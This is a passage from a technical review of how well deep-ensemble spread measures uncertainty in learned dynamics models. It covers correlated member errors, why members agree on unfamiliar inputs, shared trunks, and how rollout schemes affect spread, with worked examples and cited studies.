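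Many implementations reduce the computed spread further by dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$. The ensemble formula in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) does this. Dividing by $M$ halves the squared spread of two members. The chance that the computed spread is less than half the true spread rises from 38% to 52% for two members and from 9% to 13% for five. The multiplier for a 95% interval rises to 22.0 for two members and 3.4 for five.

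Entropy-based measures, which are common in classification, have a similar downward bias, but no fixed factor removes it. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reduces the bias with the jackknife, which recalculates an estimate with each member left out in turn. The jackknife gives exactly the divisor $M-1$ for a variance, but its correction for entropy is only approximate and may fail when there are few members.

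Even when the variance is computed with a divisor of $M-1$, the spread is too small on average, because the average of square roots is smaller than the square root of the average. With two members, the spread averages 80% of the true value, and with five it averages 94%. Gallant and Wilson avoid this bias by averaging the variances over many predictions before taking the square root.

Some signals also change with the number of members even when the true uncertainty does not. Lu and colleagues examined one such signal from MOReL, the largest difference between any two members. For Gaussian draws, its average is 1.13 times the true standard deviation with two members, 2.33 times with five and 3.08 times with ten. An engineer who removes members therefore has to lower the threshold, or the controller will accept predictions it would previously have rejected.

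### Errors that every member makes

The true outcome can differ from the members' predictions in ways that those predictions don't differ from each other. Gallant and Wilson write the error of member $m$ as $b+\delta_m$, where $b$ is an error that the training procedure produces every time and $\delta_m$ depends on the random start. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's removes $b$, so the spread depends only on the $\delta_m$.

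To see how much this matters, let each member's error $e_m$ average zero over many inputs, with variance $s^2$, and let the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. Members trained on the same data with the same design have many reasons to make similar errors, so $r$ can be high. The difference between two members' errors has variance

$$s^2+s^2-2rs^2=2s^2(1-r).$$

The squared spread, with the divisor $M-1$, equals half the average squared difference over all pairs of members. Its expected value is therefore

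$$E[d^2]=s^2(1-r).$$

The error of the ensemble's average is the sum of the $e_m$ divided by $M$. Squaring the sum gives $M$ terms with expected value $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ terms with expected value $rs^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

$$E[\bar e^2]=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term, and the ratio of squared error to squared spread is

$$\frac{E[\bar e^2]}{E[d^2]}=\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{1}{M}.$$

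The $1/M$ term comes from averaging a limited number of members, while $r/(1-r)$ comes from shared error and doesn't depend on $M$. With a correlation of 0.9 and five members, the ratio is 9.2, so the typical error is about three times the typical spread. The next table gives the square root of the ratio for other cases.

| Correlation between members' errors | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Endless members |
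|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.97 | 9.96 | 9.95 | 9.95 |

If the members' errors are unrelated, averaging cancels much of them and the spread overstates the error of the average. If the truth is one more draw, as assumed earlier, the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each member's error is then its own deviation minus the truth's deviation, which is the same for every member and makes up half of that error's variance. If the correlation is above 0.5, the spread understates the error of the average however many members there are.

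The multipliers for small samples can't correct for the error that members share. With Gaussian errors and a correlation of 0.9, the interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes contains 88% with two members, 63% with five and 55% with ten. Coverage falls because the multiplier shrinks as members are added, while the shared error stays almost the same size. Adding members gives a more precise measurement of $\tau$, but $\tau$ is only a third of the typical error.

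Gallant and Wilson measured how far ensemble spread fell short of the error in river flow forecasts. They trained ten recurrent networks on records from 1980 to 2005 for 269 catchments in western Canada, and tested them on 2013 to 2022. They divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread, corrected for the number of members, so the ratio would be 1 if the observed flows were statistically like an eleventh member. The ratio was above 1 in every catchment. It was 2.1 for the lowest tenth of predicted flows and 4.3 for the highest tenth.

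By the formula above, ratios of 2.1 and 4.3 correspond to correlations of 0.83 and 0.95. These correlations include measurement noise, since a wrong reading of the river adds the same amount to every member's error. Gallant and Wilson cite typical measurement errors of 10% to 20% at high flows and argue that errors of this size can't explain why the ratio grows so quickly. When the measured flow exceeded anything in the training record, the ratio reached 18. That figure is harder to interpret, because choosing days by their measured flow favours days when the river rose more than the networks predicted.

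The formula for the average's error also has a statistical interpretation. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) split the variance of an ensemble's average into one part due to the particular dataset and another due to randomness in training. Only the training part shrinks as $M$ grows. Huang and colleagues later called some of the paper's assumptions too restrictive, but this split requires only that the training runs be independent for a given dataset. The split leaves out errors caused by the members' shared design, which Singh notes cannot be estimated from the spread across members.

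If training randomness dominates, a larger ensemble helps considerably. With a correlation of 0.1, going from two members to ten cuts the squared error of the average by about two-thirds, compared with about 4% when the correlation is 0.9. Jain and Bates found that training randomness dominated in their classification tests, and they suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. If their figures applied to squared errors, the correlation would be about 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for the skin-lesion photographs. These values are much lower than those implied by the river forecasts, partly because Jain and Bates's theory excludes errors caused by the shared design.

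The balance may also change with model size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger language models have a larger share of epistemic uncertainty that ensembling can reveal. This is a reason to measure the correlation for each model rather than assume a value such as 0.9.

### Experiments on the number of members

Experiments show that very small ensembles lose ranking quality. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) used disagreement between copies of a policy to decide when robots in a fleet should ask a supervisor for help. Each policy scores possible actions and takes a hundred rounds of computation to find a good one, so the method normally uses two copies. Datta and colleagues compared two copies with five on the first 1,000 states that a robot visited, measuring how well disagreement predicted the distance between the robot's action and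 an expert's.

Disagreement had a correlation of 0.69 with the distance for two copies and 0.80 for five, so a linear relation accounted for 47% and 65% of the variation in the distance. Estimating uncertainty for 100 simulated robots took 0.99 seconds with two copies and 2.6 seconds with five. The higher correlation with five copies agrees in direction with the calculation for small samples, but these copies are policies, not dynamics models, and a correlation doesn't measure whether the disagreement is the right size.

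Adding members can stop helping after the first few. In tests on multiple-choice questions, *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that four models generally gave epistemic estimates about as good as those from ten. The comparison used a score of uncertainty quality, and such a score can stop improving while the prediction intervals still contain too few outcomes.

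Most experiments on dynamics models measure the reward that a controller earns. In an early example, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) planned with ensembles of different sizes on simulated systems. Reward rose with the number of members, but only marginally beyond five. For networks that predict no variance, using an ensemble doubled the reward for catching a ball in a cup and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks. Networks that predict a variance benefited more. A single network earned less but did not fail completely.

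Five was already a common choice by then, with little evidence behind it. MOPO keeps five networks out of seven, following an earlier method called MBPO. Lu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the MBPO paper did not justify these numbers, though other researchers had copied them. They also suggested that more members might be worthwhile when a robot learns from a fixed dataset, because computing time may be less of a constraint.

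Recent work often uses three members. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared dynamics ensembles of one, three, five and seven members on four tasks. A single member did worse, but the larger ensembles differed little, and the final method uses three members to save computation. Ensembles of value functions, which predict long-term reward instead of the next state, also gain little from more members beyond a certain size, but that size varies. On a simulated walking task, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) found little gain beyond three, while *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found gains up to about ten.

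A reward that stays level doesn't show that an ensemble's intervals contain enough outcomes. Lutter and colleagues' planner averages the predicted reward over the members and never uses the spread. If every member's deviation from the average were ten times smaller, the intervals would be ten times narrower, but a planner that responds only to the average prediction could earn the same reward.

The correlated-error formula also predicts that accuracy plateaus. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five members reduces the typical error to 96% of a single member's, and averaging ten reduces it to 95%. A controller would gain almost nothing from the extra five. But if the errors are Gaussian, an interval of one spread on either side of the five-member average would contain only about 24% of outcomes, instead of 68%. Researchers who looked only at the reward would miss this and conclude that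 five members were enough.

Reward tests also mostly cover the states that the controller visits. Lutter and colleagues trained their models on recordings that included near-optimal behaviour on the same tasks, so a successful planner had relevant data for much of what it did. Such a test gives little information about how ensembles of two, five and ten members would differ in a rare situation where the robot is close to falling.

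The plateau near five members is not universal. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) present NEUBAY, which trains an agent on imagined trajectories that are often 64 to 512 steps long. Each trajectory follows one member drawn from the ensemble, and the agent learns to use its history to adapt to that member's dynamics. Cutting the ensemble to 20 or 5 members reduced performance, often moderately. This is probably because NEUBAY uses the members as possible versions of the world, so removing some narrows the range of dynamics the agent trains on.

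Singh reports coverage for three and for five independently trained members, but on different test data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of member count on coverage. To measure that effect, researchers would need to train one pool of dynamics models and test subsets of different sizes on the same held-out trajectories.

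## Why members agree outside the training data

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reveal an error that every member makes. Training corrects a network's predictions only where there are data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on the starting weights, the network's design, any layers the members share and how long training lasted. Each of these can make the members' predictions similar on an unfamiliar input even when they are far from the truth.

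### Weights that training never changes

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the second was zero in every recorded step. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. For the second weight this product is always zero, so training never changes it from its random starting value.

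Suppose the true weights are 2 and 1, so the correct prediction for the input (3, 4) is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Five members learn the first weight exactly, but their second weights keep their random initial values, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Member | Second weight, before and after training | Prediction for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 6.48 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 6.32 |
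| 4 | −0.13 | 5.48 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 5.92 |

The predictions average 6.00, which is off by 4, but their spread (computed with divisor $M-1$) is only 0.40. The members agree because all their second weights started near zero. In the formula for correlated errors, an error ten times the spread corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general result. Let the rows of $X$ be the recorded inputs, with fewer records than weights and no noise in the outcomes $y$. Let the starting weights $w_0$ be independent normal draws with standard deviation $a$. Gradient descent in very small steps then ends at

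$$w = Pw_0 + X^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}y, \qquad P = I - X^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T})^{-1}X .$$

The second term of $w$ is the same for every member. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in directions absent from the recorded inputs, so the members' weights differ only in those directions. The variance of their predictions at a new input $x$ is

$$a^2\,\lVert Px\rVert^2 .$$

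In the example, $P$ removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 4). The variance is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, so the spread is 0.4. The true weights do not appear in the formula, so if the true second weight were 5, the error would be 20 but the spread would still be 0.4. If the engineer had initialized the weights with a standard deviation of 1, the spread would be 4 and match the original error by luck.

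To find the correct spread, Young assumes that the true weights are also normal draws, with standard deviation $\tau$. The exact variance of the outcome given the data is then $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance, $a^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, is $(a/\tau)^2$ times the exact value. Young tested this with 60 weights, 20 records and ensembles of 256 members, varying $a$ by a factor of about 300. The ensemble's measured variance agreed with its formula to within 1.9% in the median case, and it equalled the exact variance only where $a$ equalled $\tau$.

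Because both variances contain $\lVert Px\rVert$, the ensemble ranks inputs correctly even when every spread is far too small. Singh found similarly good ranking and poor coverage in the ANYmal model, although that network is not linear. The correct ranking depends on the true weights having the same typical size in every unseen direction. If the true weight were 1 in one such direction and 0.01 in another, equal steps in the two directions would give equal spreads, but the error would be a hundred times larger in the first.

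Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all weights towards zero, reduces the spread further. In directions with data, the prediction errors counteract the decay. In unseen directions nothing does, so after training time $t$ with decay rate $\lambda$, the starting weights have been multiplied by $e^{-\lambda t}$. When $\lambda t$ reaches 2.3, the spread in the example has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04, but the error is still 4.

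Very wide neural networks behave much like linear models during training. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained prediction as

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's output before training, $y-f_0(X)$ is its errors on the training data, and $Q(x)$ turns those errors into a correction at $x$, based on how similar $x$ is to each training input. The correction replaces $f_0$ near the data, but further away part of $f_0$ remains, and that part differs between members.

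Kobayashi and colleagues traced the spread to two kinds of randomness. In a small test problem, variation in the starting function produced a spread that grew with distance from the data. Variation in the similarity measure produced a spread that followed the angle to the data, and this part shrinks as networks get wider. At infinite width only the first part remains, and its formula contains the training inputs but not the outcomes. Two datasets with identical inputs would then give the same spread at every new input, even if one came from a robot with smooth dynamics and the other from a robot with abrupt dynamics.

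Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a related result for models that combine random, untrained features and have more features than data points. The average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model. The variance among them measures how far a model of limited width typically lies from the infinitely wide one, so it doesn't reflect errors that the infinitely wide model also makes. If the features are assumed to be Gaussian, a common simplification, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating uncertainty. Dern and colleagues show that without this assumption the variance generally has no such interpretation.

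### Extrapolation built into the design

Initializing weights near zero makes members agree in directions the training data never covered. When an input lies beyond the data in a direction the data did cover, the network's design matters more.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Any straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that, under a mild condition, a classifier's confidence in a single class approaches 100% along almost every such path. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds that the predictions of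 trained networks become nearly linear soon after leaving the training range, so the networks can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is also nearly linear there.

Suppose the drag on a robot equals the square of its speed, and the training data stop at a speed of 1. All ensemble members fit the data well, so at that speed they predict a drag of 1 and have slopes close to the true slope of 2. Suppose also that their slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each member extrapolates in a straight line beyond the data.

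| Speed | True drag | Average prediction | Error | Spread | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 0.4 | 40 |

The spread among members grows in proportion to the distance from the training data, because their slopes differ slightly. Their error grows with the square of that distance, because no member reproduces the true curve. Spread and error therefore rank inputs in the same order, but the multiplier that would correct the spread at a speed of 2 is four times too small at a speed of 5.

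Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, found that networks trained to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions can make similar errors outside the training data. In their simplest test, eight networks with different starting weights learned the energy of two atoms from ten training points, with the atoms about 0.35 to 0.45 nanometres apart. The true energy came from a known formula, so they could measure the error at any distance. Within the training range the networks' average prediction was very accurate, but outside it all eight departed from the true energy in much the same way.

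The direction of the error at long distances depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks using tanh or the sigmoid, which level off for large inputs, predicted energies that were too low, while those using ReLU or the similar CELU predicted energies that were too high. Kahle and Zipoli suspect that the ReLU and CELU networks continued the slope at the last training points. When they gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the predictions varied more at long distances, but at short distances the networks still all tended to predict slopes that were too shallow.

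The behaviour of a single unit is an unreliable guide to how a network extrapolates. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network with the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that its output grew without limit in both directions. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, but a trained network has units oriented in both directions, so some are active on each side.

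Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues later tested much larger ensembles, of 100 networks each, on several forms of carbon, including diamond and graphite (*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, 2025). They varied the members in four ways: resampling the data, applying dropout, randomizing the starting weights, and saving one network at different points in training. Outside the training data, the spread of the members' predictions often levelled off or even fell while the error grew. With 100 members, a shortage of members can't explain this.

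The tanh units in Kurniawan and colleagues' networks may explain why the members agree. When the inputs to these units become large in magnitude, each unit's output approaches 1 or −1 and stops changing. Each member's prediction then approaches a constant, and so does the difference between any two members. If the true energy continues to change, the error grows while the spread stays constant.

Networks with many inputs can approach a constant for another reason. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended to move towards the constant that would give the lowest training loss. For a model trained on squared error, that constant is the average of the training outcomes.

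Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the network's layers. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs line up with those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, which tend to add up to roughly the best constant prediction. The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

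Kang and colleagues studied the predictions of single networks. In an ensemble, members trained on the same outcomes have the same best constant prediction, so their spread shrinks if they all move towards it. Training each member on a resampled dataset changes that constant very little. If the recorded forward velocities have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, the averages of resampled sets of 10,000 records differ by only about 0.002 metres per second.

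If a member predicts its own variance, that variance can still indicate that an input is unfamiliar. The member's best constant prediction is a wide bell curve covering all the training outcomes, and Kang and colleagues found that the predicted variance increased as inputs became less familiar. A controller that uses only the spread between members would ignore that increase. However, predicted variance isn't a dependable signal for robots, since Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero outside the training data.

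A network can continue a slope under some conditions and return to a constant under others. The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to inputs that grow without limit, whereas an image's pixel values stay within a fixed range, however strange the image. A robot's dynamics model could continue a slope when a joint moves faster than in any recording, because one input is then beyond its recorded range. It could return to a constant when an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings produces features to which later layers barely respond.

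### Information that a shared trunk discards

If a shared trunk maps two inputs to the same features, each head makes the same prediction for both, so the spread across heads is also the same. Complete networks can at least form different features from the same input.

In a trot, ANYmal's diagonal pairs of legs move together. Suppose the two knees in such a pair always had equal torques in the training data, and the trunk learned to keep only their average. A recorded step with torques of 20 and 20 newton-metres gives a feature of 20. If one leg takes all the load and the torques are 40 and 0, the feature is still 20, so each of the five heads makes the same predictions as for the recorded step. If their spread was 0.014 metres per second for the recorded step, it is also 0.014 for the step with the overloaded leg.

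Separate networks could have weighted the two torques differently. One might weight them equally, and another might weight them 0.6 and 0.4. Both would compute 20 for every training step, because the torques were equal. For the overloaded leg they would compute 20 and 24, so their predictions could differ.

A trunk has to discard much of its input. ANYmal's model receives 57 numbers (45 for the state and 12 for the action) at each of 32 time steps, or 1,824 in total, and its trunk passes 256 features to the heads. Around any input there are therefore at least 1,568 independent directions in which a very small change leaves all the features the same. Most of the discarded information is probably redundant, since readings a fiftieth of a second apart are similar, and a good trunk should ignore sensor noise. But training keeps what helps predict the recorded walks, and information that was useless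 there may be important in a fall.

Heads can also agree about features that the trunk does keep. In the humanoid model in *HumanoidNDM*, each head is linear on 512 features, so it has 512 weights for each output, plus a constant. If the trunk is fixed and the training steps vary in all 512 feature directions, only one set of weights minimizes the squared error. Heads trained to completion on the same data would then be identical whatever their starting weights, and $P$ in Young's formula would be zero. The heads in *HumanoidNDM* train on different random subsets of the data, so they still differ somewhat.

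In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to compare an ensemble of three frozen trunks, each shared by five heads, with an ensemble of five complete networks. They set a threshold on disagreement that accepted 95% of familiar images, then tested images from a different collection. With the first of two network designs, the ensemble with shared trunks wrongly accepted 34% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 22% for the complete networks.

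The disadvantage disappeared when Anumasa and colleagues used the confidence of the averaged prediction instead of disagreement: the shared trunks accepted 22% and the complete networks 24%. Sharing had weakened the disagreement between members, but the average prediction remained about as useful. With the second design, the gap in disagreement was small, 36% against 34%. Both comparisons probably understate the effect on a model like ANYmal's, because three separate trunks can still disagree.

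Longer training can reduce the differences between heads further. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) followed 100 heads on one trunk as they learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The heads' predictions differed widely at first, but the differences fell almost to zero as training continued. This did not happen in every experiment.

### Training that removes the disagreement

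Complete networks can also stop disagreeing when training succeeds. Young proves this with a small artificial problem in which the input is either 0 or 1 and a fair coin has set a hidden switch. For input 0, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whether the switch is on or off. For input 1, the outcome is 1 with 90% probability if the switch is on and 10% if it is off. Every record has input 0, so the records give no information about the switch, however many there are.

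Young uses entropy, measured in nats, to calculate how uncertain a model should be about the outcome for input 1. When the position of the switch is unknown, both outcomes are equally likely, and the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Knowing the position reduces the entropy to 0.325, which comes from the remaining randomness. The difference, 0.368, is the epistemic uncertainty.

Young's theorem applies to networks that train on many such problems, each with its own switch, and are scored on their prediction at input 1. It assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that only this prediction has the lowest average loss, and that training approaches it from any starting weights. The best prediction here is 50%, since the switch is on in half of the problems. As training continues, every member's prediction approaches 50%, so the disagreement tends to zero for any number of members.

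Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The ensembles' estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early estimate was closer to the true value only because the random starting weights still had influence. The estimate would have been 0.368 if four members had predicted 10% and the other four 90%, but training penalises both predictions.

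The members' shared prediction of 50% is well calibrated, because over many problems the outcome is 1 half the time. But the ensemble wrongly labels all the uncertainty as noise. A robot that relied on this label would find no benefit in exploring, even though a single trial with input 1 would reveal the switch's position with 90% confidence and more records with input 0 would not help.

An ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear case, in which the spread comes from the starting weights. Young places practical ensembles between the two cases, because engineers tune the starting scale and stop training early. The formula for disagreement doesn't include the true uncertainty in either case. A dynamics model trained on data from many robots with different hidden properties would probably be closer to the case where disagreement collapses.

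Members can also agree because their design favours smooth predictions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks whose inputs are graphs, such as roads connected at junctions. These networks repeatedly mix the information at each point with that of its neighbours. On all eight datasets, the disagreement between separately trained members was small compared with the noise they predicted.

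Vieira and colleagues measured the benefit of an ensemble by comparing the probability it assigned to the true outcomes with the probability a single network assigned. Five-member ensembles raised this probability by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with roughly 20% in well-known studies of image models. Ten members gave almost the same results as five.

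The members also agreed on unfamiliar graph structures. In two datasets, Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles on nodes with more tightly connected neighbourhoods than those in the training data. In one dataset, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its advantage over a single network stayed below 3%. In the other, the advantage was below 1%.

The members made similar predictions with different weights. If they had settled into one region of nearby solutions, averaging their weights should have produced a network at least as good as any of them. The averaged network was generally worse than a single member, so Vieira and colleagues conclude that members with different weights were computing nearly the same function. Comparing only the weights of two members could therefore suggest variety that their predictions lack.

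For predictions at individual nodes, Vieira and colleagues derive a limit on disagreement. They measure roughness by adding up the squared differences between the predictions at neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, the members' variance, summed over all nodes, is at most

$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\rho$ is a limit on the members' average roughness, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the training data, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

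For example, an unrecorded junction might lie between two recorded ones that both have a value of 0. If a member predicts $z$ for the middle junction, its roughness is $2z^2$. A flat prediction fits the data, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is 0, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the average roughness is at most 0.02, the variance is at most 0.01 and the spread at most 0.1. But if an accident has changed the true value to 1, the average prediction is wrong by at least 0.9, because the limit on the members' disagreement does not limit their error.

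ANYmal's model isn't a graph network, so these percentages don't apply to it. Smoothness also can't explain all of Vieira and colleagues' results. On a road-traffic dataset, a graph network with a distribution over its weights gave much better probabilities than the ensemble.

Larger networks may disagree less because each may act as an ensemble of smaller ones, whose differences average out. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), whose title refers to this idea, considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member averages $K$ independent models with standard deviation $\tau$, the spread between members is only $\tau/\sqrt{K}$. With 100 models in each member, the spread is a tenth of $\tau$, while any error common to all the models remains. But *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds a larger share of epistemic uncertainty in larger models,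 so the effect of size is unsettled.

### When disagreement does grow

Separately trained networks often disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Anumasa and colleagues tested five complete networks on satellite images before and after blurring them. An entropy-based measure of disagreement rose from 0.023 on clear images to 0.263 with medium blur and 0.288 with strong blur. The ensemble was also better than one network at detecting images from another collection. With confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, a single network accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones, while the ensemble accepted 24%. Deep ensembles therefore remain a strong baseline, and a method that needs less computation has to match them before an engineer can treat it as a replacement.

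The spread grows only if the members' features preserve the way a new input differs from the training data. The members must also respond differently to that change because of their starting weights, training data or designs. Those differences must survive training, which is less likely with weight decay or when all the members approach a single best prediction. Finally, the activation functions and later layers must let the differences grow with distance from the training data. They can keep growing between ReLU networks with different slopes, but they level off when the networks' outputs approach constants.

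Even when all these conditions hold, the growth in spread may not match the error, because spread measures how the members differ from one another rather than from the truth. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) reports a case where spread and error were almost unrelated. Thirty networks trained on liquid silicon gave reasonable uncertainty estimates for the liquid. For three solid forms of silicon, the spread varied widely as the volume changed, but the error remained large and almost constant.

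Spread may also increase for reasons other than missing data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that when single models were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the variance between members was no higher on the unfamiliar ones. Members may therefore disagree more on blurred images partly because blur makes an image hard to classify, which a single network's own uncertainty would already show.

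The size of the shortfall also varies between applications. Kahle and Zipoli tested eight-member ensembles on an aluminium surface, liquid water and a benzene molecule, including conditions outside the training data. To cover 90% of the errors, they had to multiply the spread by 14 for aluminium and by 7.7 for water, but only by 1.4 for benzene. If the errors followed a bell curve and the spread were the right size, the multiplier would be about 1.6, so the benzene ensemble slightly overstated the uncertainty by this measure. The benzene ensemble also used a different network design from the other two, so the difference in results could come from the material, the network or both.

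## How far the spread falls short of the error, at one step and over long predictions

The shortfall can also change within a single rollout. Early errors carry forward into later predictions, but whether the differences between ensemble members also carry forward depends on what the controller feeds back to each member.

### Four ways to roll an ensemble forward

Suppose five ensemble members predict how far a walking robot moves in each time step. They overestimate the distance by an average of 2 millimetres per step, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre across members. If these errors stay the same, the average prediction is 200 millimetres too far after 100 steps.

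In the method of Li and colleagues, all five members start each step from the average of their previous predictions, so at step 100 their predictions still differ by only 1 millimetre. If each member follows its own predictions instead, its deviation accumulates over the 100 steps and the spread reaches 100 millimetres.

A variant of PETS picks a new member at random for each particle at every step. Each particle then follows members that predict long strides at some steps and members that predict short ones at others, so the deviations partly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 10 millimetres.

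Moment matching fits one bell curve to all the particles after each step and draws new particles from it. The curve preserves the particles' spread, but a new particle no longer starts from its own member's last prediction. In this example, the spread again reaches only 10 millimetres.

If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the members' one-step deviations, the spread after $h$ steps is as follows.

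| What each member receives | Spread after $h$ steps | After 100 steps | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all predictions | $\tau$ | 1 mm | 200 |
| Its own last prediction | $h\tau$ | 100 mm | 2 |
| The last prediction of a randomly chosen member | $\sqrt{h}\,\tau$ | 10 mm | 20 |
| A draw from a curve fitted to all predictions | $\sqrt{h}\,\tau$ | 10 mm | 20 |

After one step, the error is twice the spread under every scheme. Only separate rollouts keep that ratio over longer predictions. The factor of two comes from error that all members share, which no scheme can reveal.

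Real systems also amplify or dampen differences. If the robot's dynamics shrank every existing difference by 10% per step, the error in this example would level off at 20 millimetres and the spread of separate rollouts at 10 millimetres. Redrawing the ensemble member at each step would give a spread of about 2.3 millimetres, and feeding back the average prediction would still give 1 millimetre.

When every ensemble member receives the average prediction as its next input, the spread can grow only if the rollout reaches inputs on which the members disagree more. The spread then measures the uncertainty of the latest step and leaves out the uncertainty from earlier steps.

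### A shortfall at the first step

Singh measured the shortfall in the ANYmal model at one step and over rollouts. The recordings released with the model contain ten 20-second walks, which Singh divided into 20 trajectories of 400 steps. For each trajectory, the model receives 32 recorded steps and predicts the other 368. No file lists the walks used to train the released model, so Singh also rebuilt it with the same five heads and trained it on eight walks. The other two walks supplied four trajectories for testing. For comparison, Singh trained an ensemble of five complete models from different starting weights.

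At the first predicted step, the input is all recorded data, so the rollout scheme makes no difference. If the spread were the right size, the mean squared error would equal the squared error it predicts. The mean squared error was instead 174 times as large in the released model (95% interval 82 to 255), 7.6 times in the rebuilt model (4.0 to 9.7) and 2.6 times in the ensemble of complete models (1.6 to 2.9). The last two intervals are based on only four trajectories.

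A ratio of squares gives large errors extra weight. The released model's mean absolute error was 8.3 times its spread, whereas the ratio would be 0.8 if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread. The interval within one spread of the prediction covered 16% of outcomes, and Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 to cover 68%. Coverage was low across the 45 state variables, so the problem was not confined to a few faulty channels.

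With the squared spread as the predicted squared error, the formula for correlated errors gives correlations between members' errors of about 0.99, 0.88 and 0.71 for ratios of 174, 7.6 and 2.6. As with the river forecasts, these values include any measurement noise.

The shared trunk explains part of the shortfall. All five members share 89% of the weights behind any one member's prediction, by Singh's count, which includes each head's separate small network for the variance. At the first step, the spread of the complete models was 1.56 times that of the shared-trunk heads, with almost the same error.

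This comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing. The ensemble of complete models had 3.5 times as many parameters, and its members saw the training data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps still improved by a factor of 1.8, but the test was too small to detect an improvement of that size reliably. The spread of the complete models was also smaller than their error, so removing the shared trunk would not eliminate the shortfall.

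The spread was too small even on test walks much like the training walks, with the same robot, gait and flat ground.

### How the gap widens over a rollout

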